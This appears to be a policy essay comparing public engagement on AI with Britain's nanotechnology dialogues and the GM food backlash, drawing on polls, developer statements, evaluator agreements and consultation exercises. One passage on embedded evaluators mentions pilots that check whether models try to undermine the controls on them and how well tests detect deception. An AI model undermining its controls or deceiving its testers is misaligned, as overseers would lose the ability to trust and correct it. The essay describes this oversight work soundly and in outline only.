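Most of the rise in Americans' concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. The figure jumped to 52 per cent in 2023 and was the same in June 2026. Maynard and Dudley therefore called for early engagement in the year that opinion turned. Al-Khalili's 2018 warning was much better timed. Since 2023, concern has risen sharply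 only among adults under 30, from 42 to 55 per cent, while it has fallen from 59 to 47 per cent among people aged 50 to 64.

Opinion on AI is not completely fixed. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that favourable views of AI rose from 42 to 46 per cent between September and October, while unfavourable views fell from 51 to 45 per cent. Some of that change may be sampling error. AI has also not become a party issue the way many American disputes have. In NBC's March poll, 33 per cent of voters thought neither party would handle it well and 24 per cent saw no difference between them.

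Opinion is firmer about data centres. In September NBC News (2026) found that 45 per cent of more than 7,000 adults strongly opposed having one built in their area, while 9 per cent were strongly in favour. Nanotechnology never gave people such an obvious thing to oppose. A data centre is built in a particular place, and residents can press the local officials who decide whether to permit it, much as shoppers could press supermarkets over GM food. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres had become prominent in major American election races by October.

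Arie Rip criticised nanotechnologists for worrying about a public fear that surveys had not found. That criticism would not apply to people who worry about a backlash against AI, at least in the United States, where all these polls took place. Still, Americans have not rejected AI as Europeans rejected GM food. In the NBC poll, 56 per cent had used a chatbot or similar tool in the previous two or three months, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

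### Decisions that are still open

It is too late for upstream engagement on AI as a whole, but it may not be for particular decisions about AI. A Greenpeace campaigner who had worked on nanotechnology told the World Economic Forum that "we wish we'd spent less time worrying about the 'ology'" and more on working out which risks were real. The campaigner thought the mistake had wasted perhaps ten years. AI is an even broader label than nanotechnology, so the advice seems to apply at least as well.

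Companies already use AI for parts of AI research, but they and governments have yet to decide how much of this work people must continue to direct, or what should happen if progress becomes too fast for anyone to check. The polls above did not ask about this directly. But Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, so the public would probably have opinions on these decisions.

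Another question is whether companies should release models more capable than those already public. A release is especially hard to reverse if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then keep a copy. A citizens' jury could hardly judge each release, since the jurors could not examine the model and the company might decide within weeks. But a jury could consider beforehand what a company should have to show before a release, who should check it, and who should have access to a model that is too dangerous to release publicly.

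Governments must also decide how to use AI in public services, including whether it may decide a benefit claim without a human official. These choices are the most promising subjects for a British-style dialogue, because the body holding the dialogue could also make the decision. The 2008 healthcare funding call worked relatively well for that reason.

People can discuss how quickly AI should advance, or who should be able to stop it, without understanding how models are trained. Participants in the nanotechnology dialogues were most interested in questions of this kind. Nerlich's point about mathematics is therefore a smaller obstacle than it might seem, though she is right that most people could not usefully discuss how a developer trains a model to balance accuracy against fairness.

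Speed is a more serious problem. NanoJury UK finished its meetings in 2005, and the government's promised response had still not arrived in 2007. An AI company would probably have released several new models in that time, and the question the jurors had answered might already have been settled.

### Where AI differs from GM food and nanotechnology

Shoppers could refuse GM food once supermarkets labelled it or removed it, and retailers had a strong reason to respond to them. People have less say over AI that an employer or a public service adopts. An employee who objects may have to change jobs, and someone claiming a state benefit has no other provider to turn to. This makes a consumer boycott less likely to succeed, but it also strengthens the case for consulting people, since they can't easily opt out. Opposition may also move into politics, where companies would find the result harder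 to predict than a fall in sales.

On the other hand, many people choose to use AI. Unlike GM soya, a chatbot gives its user an obvious and immediate benefit. If the lack of benefit to consumers was an important cause of the GM backlash, AI should be less likely to provoke one. But the polls offer only limited reassurance. In NBC's March survey, the share of voters who had recently used AI was almost the same as the share who thought its risks outweighed its benefits, so some voters must have been in both groups. Pew notes that most adults under 30 use chatbots, yet they are the group whose concern has risen most in the past three years. People may find a tool useful and still fear what it will do to their prospects. About 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

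A third difference is that AI developers themselves warn of catastrophe. Monsanto tried to persuade the British that GM food was safe, and nanotechnologists generally thought public fears were exaggerated. Ortutay and Sanders write that leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Their poll found that 64 per cent of Americans also think AI is developing too fast. Developers therefore cannot easily attribute the public's worry to ignorance, as the deficit model does, because they share it. Their warnings also strengthen the case for engagement that lets the public influence what happens, rather than engagement meant to calm people. If the danger is real, reassuring the public without reducing the danger would make matters worse.

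Competition mostly weakens the comparison between nanotechnology and AI. British research councils controlled much of the money for nanotechnology research, and a council could drop an unpopular topic without risking going out of business. A few companies are racing to build the most capable AI, and one that slowed down at the public's request might lose customers and staff to the others. President Trump has similarly resisted a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. But the small number of companies could also help, because a government that wanted to act on the results of a public dialogue would have far fewer firms to regulate than it would with nanotechnology, which was spread across thousands of products.

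Finally, AI has neither the low public awareness nor the clean safety record that probably helped keep nanotechnology out of trouble. Nearly everyone has heard of AI, and Nelson already cites wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors and harmful advice from therapy chatbots. So even if the British dialogues had prevented a backlash against nanotechnology, they would have done so under much easier conditions than AI developers face.

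The third premise therefore holds only in part. AI seems to be in danger of a backlash, perhaps more than nanotechnology ever was, but it is largely past the stage at which the academies recommended starting a debate.

### The GM backlash as a model to copy

People who offer nanotechnology as a model for AI assume that the GM backlash was a failure to avoid, but some campaigners for a pause in AI development see it as a success to repeat. Groups such as PauseAI began protesting in 2023 and called for a moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The European campaign against GM crops encourages them because it defeated wealthy companies without a proven disaster or very large demonstrations.

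On this reading, the campaign against GM crops succeeded for several reasons. Small, theatrical protests attracted heavy press coverage. BSE and the cloning of Dolly the sheep alarmed people about food and genetics, although neither had anything to do with the safety of GM crops. Campaigners cast Monsanto as the villain and talked about injustice as well as risk. Supermarkets gave in, and sympathetic politicians in several governments could restrict GM crops without waiting for the rest of Europe. The advice for AI campaigners is to talk less about the probability of extinction and more about the unfairness of a few executives deciding for everyone.

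The parallel has weak points too. AI companies have been willing to lose money for years, so a drop in sales would worry them less than it worried food retailers. Their products have too many uses for a simple boycott, and many are free. In 2023 the campaigners also lacked allies in power. That has changed somewhat now that company leaders want to slow down. But a slowdown to let regulators catch up is much less than the moratorium PauseAI asked for.

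People still disagree about whether Europe was wrong to reject GM food, and therefore about whether the backlash was a failure or a success. But both sides can accept that Britain's early consultations had no visible effect on policy, while the protests and the retailers' decisions changed it within about a year. Someone who wants a say over AI could reasonably conclude from this that it is better to join a protest than a citizens' jury. To persuade them otherwise, the jury's organisers would have to show that its recommendations could change a decision.

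## How AI developers seek public trust, compared with the nanotechnology dialogues

### Being trusted and deserving trust

Public trust in a company doesn't always match how much the company deserves it. Experientia's *What does it mean to trust a technology?* summarises a 2023 essay in *Science* by Jack Stilgoe, who ran Nanodialogues. Stilgoe argues that people trust people rather than things, that institutions have to earn trust, and that more trust is not necessarily better. Trust depends on whether people think a technology is beneficial and well governed, as well as on whether it works.

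More trust can do harm if it is misplaced. Someone who believes everything a chatbot tells them about their medicines is in more danger than someone who checks. If a developer's efforts make people more trusting without changing how the company behaves, the public may end up worse off.

AI developers have tried to win trust by explaining the technology better, delivering benefits, letting outsiders inspect their work, and asking the public what it wants. Only the last resembles the nanotechnology dialogues.

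### Better messaging

In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman wrote afterwards that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" (quoted in Axios, *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that month that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible". Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* that Lehane thought the industry's job was to explain to people why AI would be good for them, their families and society.

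Altman returned to the subject in an August podcast, covered in the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, he complained that people building AI kept saying it had a 25 per cent chance of destroying the world, then said they would race ahead anyway. He thought the field had explained neither the benefits of AI nor how to reduce its harms.

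This is close to the deficit model and to the hope behind Monsanto's advertisements. But Altman does not think the public is simply ignorant. He said on the podcast that some scepticism about rapid change is probably good for society, and he wrote earlier, in April, that fear of AI was "justified".

Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* objects that the AI leaders now asking for calm raised the alarm themselves. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and in 2023 he signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The column also contrasts Altman's praise for democratic control with OpenAI's lobbying against a California AI safety bill and for a weaker European AI Act. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but the lobbying record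 doesn't depend on his opinion.

Company leaders' warnings about extinction may have contributed to the public's dislike of AI, but it is hard to tell how much, because American concern rose most when ChatGPT was also spreading. Even if the warnings turned people against AI, a developer that stopped giving them while still believing them would become less trustworthy. Explaining real benefits is reasonable, but it gives the public no influence.

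### Delivering benefits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the messaging approach in a long post on X on 15 August 2026. He was answering a critic who blamed Amodei's own warnings for turning the public against AI (Fortune, 2026). In the main passage, reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), Amodei calls the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. He says people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of finding new ways to exploit them, so they will take an advertisement about curing cancer as a deception, but "actually curing cancer" will work. He thinks the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises.

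Zeneca's cheap GM tomato purée gives this some support, because it sold well for a time, but its low price did not protect it from the backlash. A cure for cancer would show that AI is useful, but not that the company responsible can control its next model or should decide how quickly to build it. In Stilgoe's terms, the technology would be beneficial but not necessarily well governed.

Amodei seems to accept this, because he also wants rules. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei supports an AI equivalent of FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, and wants institutions to constrain the power of the leading AI companies. Until there are results, he promises to be honest about the risks, which he thinks is no worse for public trust than ignoring them. Ma notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell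 shares to the public, which gives each a financial reason to care about its reputation.

Delivering benefits is a better strategy than promising them, because outsiders can check whether a treatment works. But the company still chooses which benefits to pursue. The nanotechnology dialogues asked people about that choice, and their preferences in the 2008 healthcare exercise may have affected the choice made.

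### Letting outsiders inspect

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to its internal tools similar to what its own risk-assessment staff have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators are supposed to see the evidence on the public's behalf.

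Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal AI tools, and compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, since bank examiners have legal authority. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

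METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, and publishing the evidence could have been a mistake, but without it readers have to trust METR instead of checking its reasoning. METR was at least allowed to say that the redactions mattered and to list the kinds of evidence affected.

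The evaluators' funding is another weakness. In September Anthropic announced that it would also use evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying the firm that will judge it while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators.

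OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These are narrower pilots:

- **Apollo Research:** six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **Transluce:** staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

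Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. However, OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

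Of the strategies that don't involve the public, inspection does the most to make companies trustworthy, because a company that expects experts to check its work has a reason to behave better. But the evaluators' remit resembles that of Britain's GM committee. They assess whether a model is safe and whether the company's tests would catch it misbehaving. Nobody has asked them to judge whether the model is worth building, who will gain from it, or whether people want their jobs to change this fast. Favourable reports from METR could therefore reassure the public as little as the GM committee's approvals did.

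### Asking the public

Companies have also asked the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that experiments with public decision-making, asked roughly 1,000 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly on a list of principles known as a constitution, which its staff had compiled. Participants in the exercise used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

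The organisers turned the statements with wide support into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic then trained a small research model on each constitution. The two models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The clearest effect on a product came in March 2024, when Anthropic added a principle about disability from the exercise to Claude 3's constitution.

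OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It said that the results would not bind it, at least at first. In 2024 it set up a team to continue the work. In August 2025 it reported on a consultation in which more than 1,000 people from 19 countries compared possible chatbot answers to contentious questions. OpenAI checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that they mostly matched. Where they didn't, staff drafted changes, adopted some, and put off or rejected others.

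Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has held larger discussions with several companies. Participants read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. The first of these forums on generative AI, with Meta in 2023, involved about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants thought it was acceptable for a chatbot to behave like a human, or to use past conversations to improve its answers, if users knew about it. In 2025, companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere joined a forum on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for people. The forums give a better picture of considered opinion than an ordinary poll, but particular product decisions are hard to trace to them.

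These exercises are now old by the standards of AI, and developers have more recently turned towards expert advice. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which its staff wrote with comments from outside specialists. By April it had asked Christian leaders how to guide Claude's moral development, according to Platformer. Anthropic expects to put a billion dollars into evaluation with Accenture, a thousand times what OpenAI gave its ten teams.

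NanoJury UK makes a useful comparison because it was also small and had no formal power.

| | NanoJury UK | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 consultation | Stanford forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who set the topic?** | The organisers, though jurors chose a separate topic for the first half | Anthropic and its partner | OpenAI | Stanford and the companies |
| **How early was it?** | Before most uses of nanotechnology | After Claude's release | Almost three years after ChatGPT's release | After chatbots had spread, but while agents were fairly new |
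| **Who paid?** | Greenpeace UK and others | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mainly company sponsors |
| **Did anyone have to reply?** | No; officials promised a response that had not come by 2007 | No, but Anthropic tested the results | No, but OpenAI reported what it had adopted | No |
| **Could the answer be "do not build this"?** | Yes, as a recommendation | Not in practice | Not in practice | Not in practice |

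Anthropic and OpenAI respond to public suggestions better than the British government did. A company that controls its own product can act on a suggestion in weeks, while NanoJury's recommendations needed a government department willing to take them up. But the companies consulted the public on a narrower question. They asked people to help decide how an existing chatbot should behave, whereas NanoJury's members could discuss what public money should support and when research needed a jury.

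### The charge of participation-washing

Participation-washing means involving the public to make decisions look legitimate without letting people influence those decisions. Mona Sloane and colleagues brought the term into the debate about machine learning in 2020. They warned that companies could benefit from people's contributions without giving them any power, and that participation alone does not make a project fair.

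Research on commercial practice suggests that the worry is justified. In 2025 Emma Kallina and colleagues compared 56 guidance documents on responsible AI with what companies do, using a survey of 130 practitioners and ten interviews. The guidance recommended involving people in order to share power and discover harms, but companies mostly involved them for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with the law. This is closer to market research than dialogue, and it tends to miss people who are affected by a product but will never buy it.

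Governments do not necessarily listen better than companies. Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno studied how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited public comments on AI. In each country, fewer than 1 per cent of people took part, and officials made little visible use of the comments. Moving a dialogue from a company to a ministry would therefore not be enough to give it influence, as the Nanotechnology Engagement Group had already found in Britain.

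The public had limited input in the company exercises, but that input still changed some decisions. Claude 3 had a principle about disability because members of the public proposed one, and OpenAI edited its Model Spec. A disabled user might benefit more from that principle than anyone did from NanoJury's unanswered recommendations. Calling these exercises pure participation-washing would therefore be unfair.

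But the companies gave up very little in making these two changes, neither of which delayed a release, closed off a market or gave a competitor an advantage. The research council had also given up little with its 2008 healthcare funding call. A company would provide much better evidence of good faith if it gave up something valuable because the public had asked, and none of these exercises produced an example of that.

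### Who should host the dialogue

Nanotechnology offers one precedent for dialogue with a company. In the last of the four Nanodialogues experiments, members of the public talked with Unilever, which makes soap, shampoo and food, about consumer products it might develop. Unilever was a participant rather than the host, because Demos and Lancaster University organised Nanodialogues and a government programme paid for most of it. The company did not have to act on what it heard, and by 2007 it had not formally responded.

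The precedent therefore shows only that a large company will listen to people outside conventional market research when someone else organizes the discussion. It doesn't show that a company can run such a discussion credibly by itself, or that listening will change what it sells.

The fourth premise, that developers can do what public bodies did, holds for modest questions. A developer can credibly ask the public how its chatbot should handle politics or what the chatbot should remember about a user, because the developer has little to lose from the answers and outsiders can compare its published rules with what people said. It may even be the best host for such a dialogue, since it controls the product.

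A company preparing to sell shares cannot neutrally host a discussion of the questions people care about most, such as whether it should slow down or leave a model unbuilt. It would choose the question, the briefing and the witnesses, and it would lose money if the participants told it to hold back. Even a scrupulous company would struggle to convince people that it had not steered the result.

An independent host would solve much of that problem, but NanoJury UK had one and still received no answer. The company would also have to commit in advance to give the kind of reasoned reply the Engagement Group recommended, and to give it before making the decision. The agreements with METR and Apollo Research are a partial model for this, because the evaluators can tell the public when a company has withheld something. A jury's organisers could have a similar right to say which questions the company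 refused to discuss or which documents it withheld.

Funding could come from a pool that all the large developers pay into, as Anthropic has suggested for evaluators, so that no single company could punish an unwelcome result. Even then, a developer that agreed to hold back a model could fall behind one that had not taken part. Only a government could apply the result to every developer, so for decisions about whether to build, the host needs to be a public body with the power to act, or an independent organisation that such a body has promised to answer.
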